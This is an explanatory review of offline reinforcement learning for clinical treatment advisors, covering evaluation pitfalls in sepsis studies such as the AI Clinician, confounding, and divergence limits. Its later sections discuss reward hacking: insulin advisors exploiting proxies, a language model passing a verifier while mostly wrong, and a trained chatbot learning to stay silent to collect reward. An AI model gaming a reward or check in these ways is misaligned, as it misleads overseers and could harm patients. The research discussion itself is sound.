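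The choice of evaluation method can change which policy looks best. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, varying the evaluation method and the reward. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones. A learned policy could be worse than random treatment, but the ranking shouldn't depend on the evaluation method, so at least some of these rankings must be wrong.

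### The AI Clinician

The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the US. They used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states, and divided each treatment into five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100. They trained 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value.

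On the test data, weighted importance sampling estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* said the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. In the test data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give an average score of 67.2 without discounting. The clinicians scored 56.9, so discounting apparently lowered scores by about 15%. With the same discounting, a group with no deaths would score about 85. Taken literally, the estimate implies that better doses of two treatments would have prevented nearly every death.

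Differences in how ill the patients were could also explain the lower mortality among those whose treatment matched the advice. Patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, yet vasopressor doses closely matched the advice 58% of the time. At least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from periods when the patient received no vasopressor, which usually means the patient was less ill. Patients whose treatment matched a rule of never giving vasopressors would probably also have lower mortality, because they would be the ones healthy enough to do without them.

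Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the AI Clinician paper, had described several of these problems a few months before it came out. The policies they trained on similar data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated aggressive treatment poorly. It had almost no examples of these patients going without treatment, and wrongly rated that as the better option.

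They also found the recommendations were unstable. They sorted patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. If a recommendation changes when a designer reruns the same software on the same data, its departure from practice is unlikely to reflect a medical discovery.

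Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noted that in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to difficult cases in which the AI and the clinicians disagree, so deaths in those cases count against the clinicians but barely affect the AI's score.

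They then re-created the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, the re-created system recommended nothing for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the re-creation had used different patients and a different model, and that one hand-picked patient proves little. This seems right. They explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received a drug. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited from the same effect, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

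That answer explains the odd result, but a high score from a method that can rank giving no drugs above ordinary care is weak evidence for any policy that differs much from practice. The system recommends more vasopressor overall, but its score could still reflect a subtler selection of healthier patients. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where two policies differ, whichever one is right, and say that the system needs prospective testing before clinical use.

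The reply also shows that a loose support constraint helps little with evaluation. The AI Clinician could only recommend actions that clinicians had taken fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the action it recommended. This rules out bizarre advice, but if clinicians took the recommended action 5% of the time at each of five decisions, only about 3 patients in 10 million would receive it at all five.

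Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour time steps. A patient's blood pressure can drop sharply, prompt a clinician to give a vasopressor, and recover, all within four hours. The summary of those four hours may then show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor, and the software may learn that this is good treatment.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested this concern with insulin. In real intensive care records, when a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same time step, standard processing reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. The researchers then trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes and let each algorithm treat those patients. When trained on four-hour steps, all three did worse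 than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. Yet fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than agents trained on such coarse steps achieved.

One of the three algorithms only imitated the clinician, so an algorithm can stay close to a distorted record without staying close to actual practice. With the original timings, the two algorithms that learned from outcomes outperformed the simulated clinician, and fitted Q-evaluation predicted their results fairly well. Real patients are harder to simulate, but in this simulation the departures from practice were improvements, and the evaluation could detect them.

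### Reasons that the record omits

The main problem so far has been too few matching patients. But even with many matching patients, confounding can mislead an evaluation, because researchers can adjust for how sick patients were only to the extent that the records show it.

Suppose a thousand patients have identical records, but half of them look much worse to the clinician at the bedside. Of those who look worse, 40% will die whatever the dose, compared with 10% of the others. Clinicians give a high dose to 80% of the worse group and 20% of the better group. Mortality is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% among high-dose patients and 16% among low-dose patients. The dose has no effect, yet a low dose appears to halve mortality, and adding more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

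This situation is probably common in sepsis. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which develops a method to limit the resulting error, clinicians in a widely used sepsis database probably relied on information that it doesn't contain. End-of-life care is especially difficult to evaluate. Clinicians often stop vasopressors because the patient is moving to comfort care, but according to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), historical records don't label whether they stopped for this reason or because the patient had recovered. Across studies, 0% to 84% of intensive care deaths follow withdrawal of treatment.

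Komorowski and colleagues tried to remove such patients from the AI Clinician's data. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, stopped receiving them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. This rule is a sensible guess at who was in comfort care, but it would also exclude patients who died because someone stopped their vasopressors too early. An evaluation on the remaining data could make stopping them early look safer than it is.

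The reward can introduce a similar error. Rhee's stroke study scored policies mainly by patients' disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. The learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then replaced each outcome with its difference from the outcome predicted from the patient's condition before treatment, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). When the study used disability at one year instead, the same adjustment reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

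The correction may have removed some real benefit along with the bias. Rhee's cautious estimate is that it removes about 27% of any true effect, but adding that back gives only about 0.0034. The uncorrected result had also passed a standard check that measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues relied on a similar check for their vasopressin rule. According to Rhee, the standard check doesn't cover bias that enters through the reward.

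Researchers can check for some signs of confounding. If the weights are right, applying them should make groups that received different treatments similar in their recorded characteristics, a property called covariate balance. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the standard sepsis problem, which has up to 18 four-hour steps. With all 25 actions, the variance of the balance estimates diverged by the fourth step.

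This isn't surprising, since choosing among 25 actions at each of four steps allows 390,625 treatment sequences, and the usual dataset has fewer than 20,000 patients. Spear and colleagues conclude that either existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy to assess them. Neither possibility would reassure someone deciding whether to follow the advice.

### Hard to verify does not mean worse

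None of this shows that departures from practice harm patients. If only 24 patients match, the data provide almost no evidence about whether the policy is good or bad. Overestimation is a reason to expect the policy to do worse than estimated, but it could still do better than current practice.

The less precise an estimate is, the less it should change a designer's beliefs. Suppose a designer believes that departures of a certain kind have no effect on deaths on average, but that their individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An evaluation then suggests that one such departure prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients. The designer's best guess should be about 8 deaths prevented per 100 if the estimate's standard error is 1 percentage point, but only about 0.6 if it is 8 points. With evidence that poor, the best guess stays close to the starting belief, which must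 come from other sources, such as physiology or earlier trials.

Trials don't support a general presumption against departing from expert practice either. Giving vasopressin earlier looked beneficial in patient records but showed no benefit in a large trial. However, trials in older patients favored a lower blood pressure target than clinicians were achieving.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that researchers built from hospital records to compare treatment policies. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 actions, but clinicians took only 13% of the state–action combinations more than 20 times. For the rest, the records contain too little data, so the simulator uses assumed outcomes. By default, a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones in that state, while under an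 alternative setting it kills the patient.

A policy of choosing treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the default and 1% under the alternative. Even the rate for the clinicians' policy falls from 78% to 42%, because clinicians use at least one rare treatment in nearly half of stays.

Alif and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range for each policy. The low end assumes that rare treatments are fatal, and the high end depends on how much benefit they might have. Without assuming anything about the benefit, the researchers could identify a definite winner in only 6.6% of comparisons in which at least one policy used rare treatments. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raises the figure to 46.3%. But someone proposing an unusual treatment would dispute that assumption, and allowing for even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowers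 the figure to 24.9%.

These ranges account only for the missing outcomes of rare treatments. They assume that the estimates for common treatments are correct, so a treatment that appears definitely best could still be the wrong choice because of confounding.

### Why policies near practice are easier to check but have less to gain

KL divergence gives a simple limit on how much the records can reveal. If D is the divergence between the new policy and practice over a whole stay, then in a large dataset the effective sample size is at most a fraction

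e^(−D)

of the patients. In the example with five decisions and 30% agreement, D is 5 × ln(1/0.3), or 6.02, and e^(−6.02) is the same 0.24% as before. Pei and colleagues' best-of-8 method allows a divergence of up to about 12 over a stay, at which fewer than 1 in 100,000 patients would count, although the actual divergence may be much lower.

D also limits how much the policy can change outcomes. The death rate can't differ from the rate under current practice by more than √(D/2). When D is 0.02, up to 98% of the data counts, but the death rate can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. The change would usually be far smaller, since the limit assumes that every changed decision determines whether a patient lives or dies.

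A designer can use this by testing one departure at a time. Suppose the advisor advises on only one of the five decisions and leaves the other four to clinicians. A patient's treatment then has to match the advice at only one decision, so 3,000 patients in 10,000 qualify instead of 24. But the benefit is also smaller. If each changed decision lowers the risk of death by 1 percentage point, and the advice changes 70% of the decisions it covers, advising on one decision saves 0.7 lives per 100 patients, compared with 3.5 for advising on all five.

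Alif and colleagues give an example of the same trade-off. When restricted to common treatments, one learned policy has a survival rate of 80.3% no matter how the simulator fills its gaps. Without the restriction, its survival rate could be anywhere from 70.5% to 83.8%. The restriction removes this uncertainty, but it also rules out reaching 83.8%.

Small gains are hard to confirm even when the estimates are fairly precise. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* trained a policy with a KL penalty and estimated its value in several ways. Weighted importance sampling gave 9.18 for the policy and 8.60 for clinicians, while fitted Q-evaluation gave 18.42 and 17.76. The policy scored higher under both methods, but the two estimates of the clinicians' value differ by 9.16, far more than the policy's apparent gain of 0.58 or 0.66.

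The usual cautious method, which Komorowski and colleagues used, is to pick the policy whose expected gain has the highest lower limit. This tends to favor policies close to practice. Take the advisor that speaks up once and the one that speaks up five times, this time with records of 100,000 patients. The first has an expected gain of 0.7 lives per 100, with a margin of about 0.5, and the second has an expected gain of 3.5, with a margin of about 5. Their lower limits are +0.2 and −1.5, so a designer using this method would choose the first. That is reasonable if a bad policy would be a disaster, but in this example it gives up four fifths of the expected benefit.

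## How far closeness protects when the objective is wrong

An advisor can give bad advice even when its estimates are accurate, because the score it tries to raise may leave out something that matters to patients. Suppose a designer scores an insulin advisor by the share of the day that a patient's blood glucose stays below 180 mg/dL. This score is reasonable under ordinary care, because clinicians seldom give enough insulin to push glucose dangerously low, so patients who spend less time above 180 tend to be better off. But a patient whose glucose stays at 40 all day, low enough to cause seizures, gets a perfect score. An advisor that searches for the highest score will therefore learn to give far too much insulin. Raising a proxy reward while making the intended outcome worse is called reward hacking.

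Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as the proxy for short journey times. The two correlate among ordinary drivers, but a self-driving car can raise the average speed by parking on a highway on-ramp, which stops the cars behind it from merging and slowing the traffic.

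### What a divergence limit guarantees

A proxy is most trustworthy near the behavior for which someone designed it, which is a good reason to keep an advisor close to practice. A limit on KL divergence also gives a guarantee about hazards. If p is the hazard rate under practice, q is the rate under the advisor and D is the largest divergence allowed, then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ D

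The left side is the divergence after all actions are grouped as either hazardous or safe, and grouping cannot increase it. If 1% of clinicians' decisions for a certain kind of patient are hazardous and D is 0.02, the hazard rate under the advisor can reach about 3.6%.

Divergence adds up over a course of treatment, so a limit of 0.02 on each of 18 decisions allows a total of 0.36. At that total, if 1% of courses are hazardous under existing practice, up to about 18% could be hazardous under the advisor.

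| Hazard rate under practice | Highest rate with D = 0.02 | Highest rate with D = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 43% |

The frequency of the rarest hazards can grow by the largest factor. An advisor reaches this worst case only if it uses its whole allowance for departing from expert practice to make the hazard more common. But a proxy that happens to reward the hazard pushes the advisor toward doing so.

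In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. They point out that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. In the example where 1% of clinicians' decisions are hazardous, removing the hazard takes a divergence of only 0.01. A limit of 0.02 permits both an advisor that never recommends the hazard and one that recommends it 3.6 times as often as clinicians do.

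A tighter limit doesn't solve this. To guarantee that the share of hazardous courses won't double from 1% to 2%, total divergence must stay below 0.004, or about 0.0002 per decision. A limit that tight would also keep the advisor from removing the hazard.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee changing the policy in the right direction if it uses only the proxy and the reference policy. Suppose two treatments earn the same proxy reward, but one helps patients and the other harms them. If their effects on patients were swapped, every score and penalty would stay the same, so the method would make the same changes. Those changes can't reduce use of the harmful treatment and preserve use of the helpful one in both cases. A penalty may still work on a particular problem, but a guarantee requires other information about which treatment helps and which harms.

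A penalty also limits divergence only indirectly. Moya and colleagues show that when rewards run from 0 to 1 and training starts from the reference policy, the divergence can't exceed the room left to improve on the proxy, divided by β. If existing practice already scores 0.7 on the proxy, a designer needs a β of 15 to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.02.

### Comparing the states that treatment leads to

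Small hourly changes in an advisor's recommendations can greatly affect patients' outcomes. Suppose clinicians have a 0.1% chance each hour of making a choice that leaves the patient permanently worse off, and an advisor raises this to 0.4%. The hourly divergence is only 0.0026, but after three days 25% of patients are in the worse state, compared with 7% under existing practice. The hourly divergence would be the same if the choice did no lasting harm, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing patients' later states, not just the actions taken.

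Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later times counting for less. They tested this on an FDA-approved simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The advisor monitored glucose and gave insulin. Its true reward was a standard measure of health risk, while its proxy reward prioritized saving money on insulin. The reference policy imitated a conventional automatic controller.

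With no penalty, the advisor scored −599.0 on the true reward (in thousands), far below the reference policy's −72.6. With a penalty on the difference in actions, the advisor avoided this drop but did not improve on the reference policy, and its best score was −73.4. With a penalty on the difference in occupancy measures, it scored −47.6. An advisor trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4, so the occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the possible gain over the reference policy.

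Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the reason with a policy whose actions were close to the reference policy's. It tended to give slightly less insulin at each step, which saved money, but these small reductions left typical glucose levels far above the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures detects this because the reference policy seldom lets glucose get that high.

The same ordering appeared in three other simulated tasks. In the pandemic task the software sets lockdown rules, and in the tomato task a robot can stand under a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows true reward, so higher numbers are better.

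| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty columns show a best case, because they report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer couldn't have seen. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of the penalty on actions, and none had a median score above the reference policy's. Only 10 of the 42 versions of the penalty on occupancy did. The most successful type beat the reference policy at three of seven strengths, and its score fell to −113.3 when the penalty was strongest. A designer who chose a strength without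 seeing the true reward could easily have left the simulated patients worse off than under the reference policy.

Their theory offers some help with this choice. It replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which punishes rare events much more heavily. Where an advisor makes a situation 100 times more common than it is under the reference policy, KL counts that situation as ln 100, or 4.6, while χ² counts it as 99. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, then

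true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward. Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25. The true gain is then at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. If χ² is 1 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the advisor might be worse than the reference policy.

The guarantee depends on r, which involves the unknown true reward. But r concerns only ordinary cases under the reference policy, so a designer could estimate it by asking experts to rate a sample of existing cases. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions have no comparable guarantee. However a designer scales such a penalty, there is some problem in which a policy improves the penalised score but does worse on the true reward.

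For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the answer doesn't affect which question comes next. The success of action penalties in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they would work for treatment over several days.

Applying the better penalty in a hospital would be difficult, though. The insulin advisor learned by treating simulated patients, so the researchers could observe which states it led to. A designer with only hospital records has to predict those states, and the predictions are least reliable for policies far from practice. A group of clinicians is also probably less consistent than the well-tuned controller that the experiment's reference policy copied.

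### When the proxy makes very large errors

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on a simple proxy reward and tracked a separate "real" reward that closely agreed with it at the start. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve as optimisation continued, rising to a peak and then falling. A limit on divergence can stop training near the peak, but the location of the peak depends on the real reward, which is normally hidden.

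The size of the proxy's errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not fix a proxy whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the chance that an action's proxy reward is too high by more than t is 1/t³. If an advisor shifts 0.1% of its recommendations to actions with errors above 1,000, its average proxy reward rises by at least 1, and its divergence from expert practice is 0.013. If it shifts them to actions with errors above 1,000,000, the increase is at least 1,000 and the divergence is 0.034. Patients get no benefit in either case, because the whole increase is error. With a thinner tail, where the chance is e^(−t), the same increases of 1 and 1,000 would require divergences of about 1 and 1,000.

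A fixed penalty therefore fails badly with heavy tails. An advisor that always chose actions with errors above 1,000,000 would have a divergence of only about 41, which is trivial next to its gain in proxy reward. A hard limit would at least keep the advisor near existing practice, even if the advisor used all the divergence it was allowed to pursue errors. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem training a language model. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty effectively stopped restraining it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model learned nothing, so they switched to a hard limit.

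Designers of medical software can avoid the most extreme version by using a score with a fixed range, such as −100 for death and +100 for survival. They also have to limit the software's predictions to that range, since learning algorithms can greatly overestimate values, as they did in Rhee's stroke study.

Later work on language models suggests that distance from a reference may be the wrong thing to penalise. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change in the model produces a large change in score. If the true reward changes smoothly, a sharp peak is probably an error. Their method did better than a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. It would probably help less with the insulin proxy, because each unit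 saved earns only a little more reward, so there may be no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their method avoids regions where the proxy is smooth but wrong.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

A model that imitates clinicians may be wrong about what they would never do, so an advisor kept close to the model may still recommend something clinicians always avoid. Suppose clinicians never give a certain dose, but the imitator's uncertainty leads it to assign that dose a probability of 1%. An advisor with a divergence of 0.02 from the imitator can then recommend the dose 3.6% of the time, which makes its divergence from the clinicians themselves infinite.

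Cohen and colleagues argue that closeness protects less in unfamiliar situations, even when the advisor is kept close to an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computer program that could explain the behavior it has observed, initially giving shorter programs more weight. One program might be "act like these clinicians", and another "act like these clinicians until some new event happens, then do whatever gets the highest score". Both fit the records equally well until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can rule out the second.

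The imitator must therefore assign some probability to a sudden switch to score-chasing after some event. The simpler the score and the event are to describe, the higher that probability. An advisor can wait for the event and then make the switch. The switch adds to its divergence from the imitator, but continuing to chase the score afterward adds almost no more.

According to the theorem, after any event that has never happened before, some policy gets a nearly perfect score while staying within a limited divergence from the imitator. In a hospital, the event might be the arrival of a new drug or disease. The limit depends on the length of the shortest programs that describe the score, the event and one further number, plus a constant. It doesn't depend on how safely the people being imitated behaved. More training data helps only by including the simplest events so that they are no longer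 new, and in theory this happens extraordinarily slowly.

To test whether something similar happens in real systems, Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, play a teacher talking to a student. The teacher's reward was an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the total divergence from the reference policy, which was Mixtral before this training, to 10 or 20 per conversation.

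The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect points. As the theory predicts, the teacher used most of its permitted divergence early, in switching to silence, and staying silent then added little. With a limit of 20, silence took up an even larger share of longer conversations, although the average divergence per word was lower. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the original model's over the trained model's 85% of the time with a limit of 10 and 89% with a limit of 20.

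A divergence of 10 is enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the trained model was further from real people than from the imitator.

These limits are much looser than 0.36, but even a limit of 0.36 would let the probability of an event rise from 1 in 22,000 to about 6%. Some medical designs, such as Pei and colleagues' best-of-8 advisor, have limits about as loose as the teacher's.

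The evidence for the theorem is weaker. The theorem describes an imitator that no computer could run, and Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment supports parts of their argument but does not test all of it. In particular, the best-scoring behavior in the theory is simple to describe because it scores best, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple to describe whatever its score.

They propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the clinicians and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose there are three plausible models of how clinicians choose a dose:

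| | Usual dose | High dose | Very high dose | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 28% | 2% | |
| Model B | 75% | 25% | 0% | |
| Model C | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 85%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 15% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than clinicians do. Limiting divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from clinicians, and any action that clinicians never take keeps a probability of zero.

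Asking for help is less of a drawback for an advisor than for a system that has to act alone, because a clinician is already there and can decide without a recommendation. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Training several models and comparing them would approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where outcomes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

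### Whether any penalty strength works

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests whether any penalty strength can block reward hacking and still allow the best policy. It compares three policies: a safe one that serves as the reference, a hacking one trained on the proxy, and the best one, trained on the true reward. For a strength to work, the best policy must rank above the other two.

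Suppose the proxy rewards are 10 for the safe policy, 14 for the best and 20 for the hacking one, and the penalty is β times the distance from the safe policy. The best policy is at a distance of 2 and the hacking policy is at a distance of 3. The best policy beats the safe one only if 14 − 2β exceeds 10, so β must be below 2. It beats the hacking policy only if 14 − 2β exceeds 20 − 3β, so β must be above 6. No value satisfies both. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 8, any β between 1 and 2 would work. A penalty can therefore favor the best policy over the hacking one only if the hacking policy is far enough from the safe one for its extra penalty to outweigh its extra proxy reward.

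Opryshko and colleagues ran this test in four gridworlds, simple simulations of an agent moving around a grid. In one, the agent should collect diamonds, but pressing a switch makes worthless rocks earn more proxy reward. The researchers trained each policy ten times and calculated the distance between occupancy measures using both KL and a version of χ².

For policies that choose each action with a probability based on its estimated value, no penalty strength worked in any of the ten runs in three of the four gridworlds, but one worked in every run in the fourth. For policies that take the action with the highest estimated value but act randomly 5% of the time, some strength worked in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the gridworld and the measure of distance. No strength worked for either type of policy in the gridworld with rocks and diamonds.

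These are toy problems, and Opryshko and colleagues were comparing the penalty with their own method, so they had some incentive to find fault with the penalty. They also ranked three finished policies instead of training a new one with the penalty. Penalised training might find a compromise that is better than the safe policy, though worse than the best one. That would be useful in a hospital, where few people expect an advisor to be perfect. But the test also favoured the penalty in one way, because it counted a success if any penalty strength worked, even though a designer who doesn't know the true reward would have trouble finding the right strength.

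### Improving the reference or the reward

The tomato task suggests how much the reference policy matters. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17, while Opryshko and colleagues mostly found no penalty strength that worked in their own version of the task. One likely reason is that Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and added 10% random moves, so it was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained in a version of the task without the trick.

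A better reference can also create a workable range in the numerical example. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy reward of 12 instead of 10, and the best policy is 0.5 away from the safe policy while the hacking policy is still 3 away. Any β between 2.4 and 4 then works. A better reward can also help. If the designer keeps the original reference but corrects the hacking policy's proxy reward from 20 to 15, any β between 1 and 2 works.

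*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces software for making such corrections. The software trains a policy on the flawed proxy and shows people examples of that policy's behavior alongside examples from a reference policy. People say which they prefer, and the software learns a correction to add to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the rest unchanged. The software then repeats the process with the corrected reward.

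Fixing a few steps may be enough, so the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also doesn't require a very good reference policy, because the reference only serves as a contrast to help people spot what has gone wrong. For an insulin advisor, clinicians could compare simulated glucose charts and would probably notice quickly if glucose stayed high all day.

Moya and colleagues trained a language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, but the automatic check looked only at the last two digits. The model learned to pass the check 99.4% of the time while getting only 2.2% of answers right. When the researchers took a random quarter of the answers that passed and also told the training software whether each one was correct, the model got 95.2% right.

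Labels this clear are rare in medicine, since a patient can die after a good decision. Expert reviewers could judge the decisions instead, but they may mark down a treatment just because it is unusual. A reward corrected with their judgments would then pull the advisor back toward existing practice, even with no penalty for departing from it.

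## What staying near expert practice gives up

An AI advisor that copies clinicians will also copy the mistakes they share. How much harm this does depends on how far ordinary care falls short, and on whether the constraint would have blocked the better treatment or merely not led the advisor to suggest it.

### Breath sizes on a ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Breaths that are too large can overstretch and injure the lungs, so guidelines give a target of about 6 mL of air per kilogram of predicted body weight. Doctors calculate this weight from height and sex, because lung size has little to do with how heavy someone is.

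In a 2026 conference abstract, Schmid and colleagues compared the breath volumes clinicians set for 11,228 patients with those an AI advisor recommended. They also gave the patients' data and the advisor's recommendations to two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and told them to follow the guidelines, including the target of 6.

| | Median volume (mL/kg) | Middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
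| Clinicians | 6.9 | 6.1 to 7.6 |
| AI advisor | 6.8 | 6.1 to 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.8 to 6.3 |
| Llama 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 to 6.0 |

If clinicians set tidal volumes too high, this advisor would barely lower them overall. For a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg, the difference between 6.9 and 6.0 mL/kg is 63 mL per breath.

It is much less clear that this difference hurts anyone. Schmid and colleagues reported no patient outcomes. The best-known evidence for the target is a 2000 trial by the ARDS Network, a group of US hospitals. It compared 6 mL/kg with 12 mL/kg in patients with acute lung injury, and 31% of patients died at the lower setting, compared with 40% at the higher one. That is good evidence against 12, but it doesn't show that 6.0 is better than 6.9. In *Lung-Protective Ventilation Over 6 Years at a Large Academic Medical Center*, Gao, Howard and colleagues count anything up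 to 8 as lung-protective, and more than three quarters of the clinicians' settings met that standard.

The table also doesn't prove that the advisor learned by imitation, since the abstract doesn't describe its training. It doesn't show that the advisor agreed with clinicians about individual patients either. An advisor that randomly shuffled the clinicians' settings among the patients would still match the median exactly. The language models' 6.0 isn't independent evidence that the clinicians were wrong, because the researchers had given the models that number.

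The guideline-based advice also had a problem. When a patient's blood is too acidic, larger breaths can help by clearing carbon dioxide, so there is some reason to go above the target. For patients with a low blood pH, GPT-4o raised the advisor's volume by a median of 0.15 mL/kg, while Llama 4 raised it by 5.3. Adding 5.3 to the advisor's overall median of 6.8 gives about 12, the volume that did worse in the ARDS Network trial. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may handle this better. Still, an advisor that copied the clinicians would have been safer for these patients than Llama 4.

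### Which patients doctors gave anticoagulants

A study of stroke prevention gives stronger evidence that common practice can be wrong, because it draws on randomised trials. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes strokes about five times as likely. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent about two thirds of these strokes but more than double the risk of major bleeding. Doctors therefore try to give them to the patients who would benefit most.

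Many doctors use a score called CHADS2 to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant to a patient with atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. Guidelines from 2006 onward recommended an anticoagulant for a score of 2 or more and allowed aspirin alone for lower scores.

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2022), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US health system for veterans. To date each doctor's first use of the score, they searched the doctors' notes for the first mention of the letters "chads". This measure is imperfect because a doctor can know about a score without writing it down, but prescribing shifted at about the time of the first mention.

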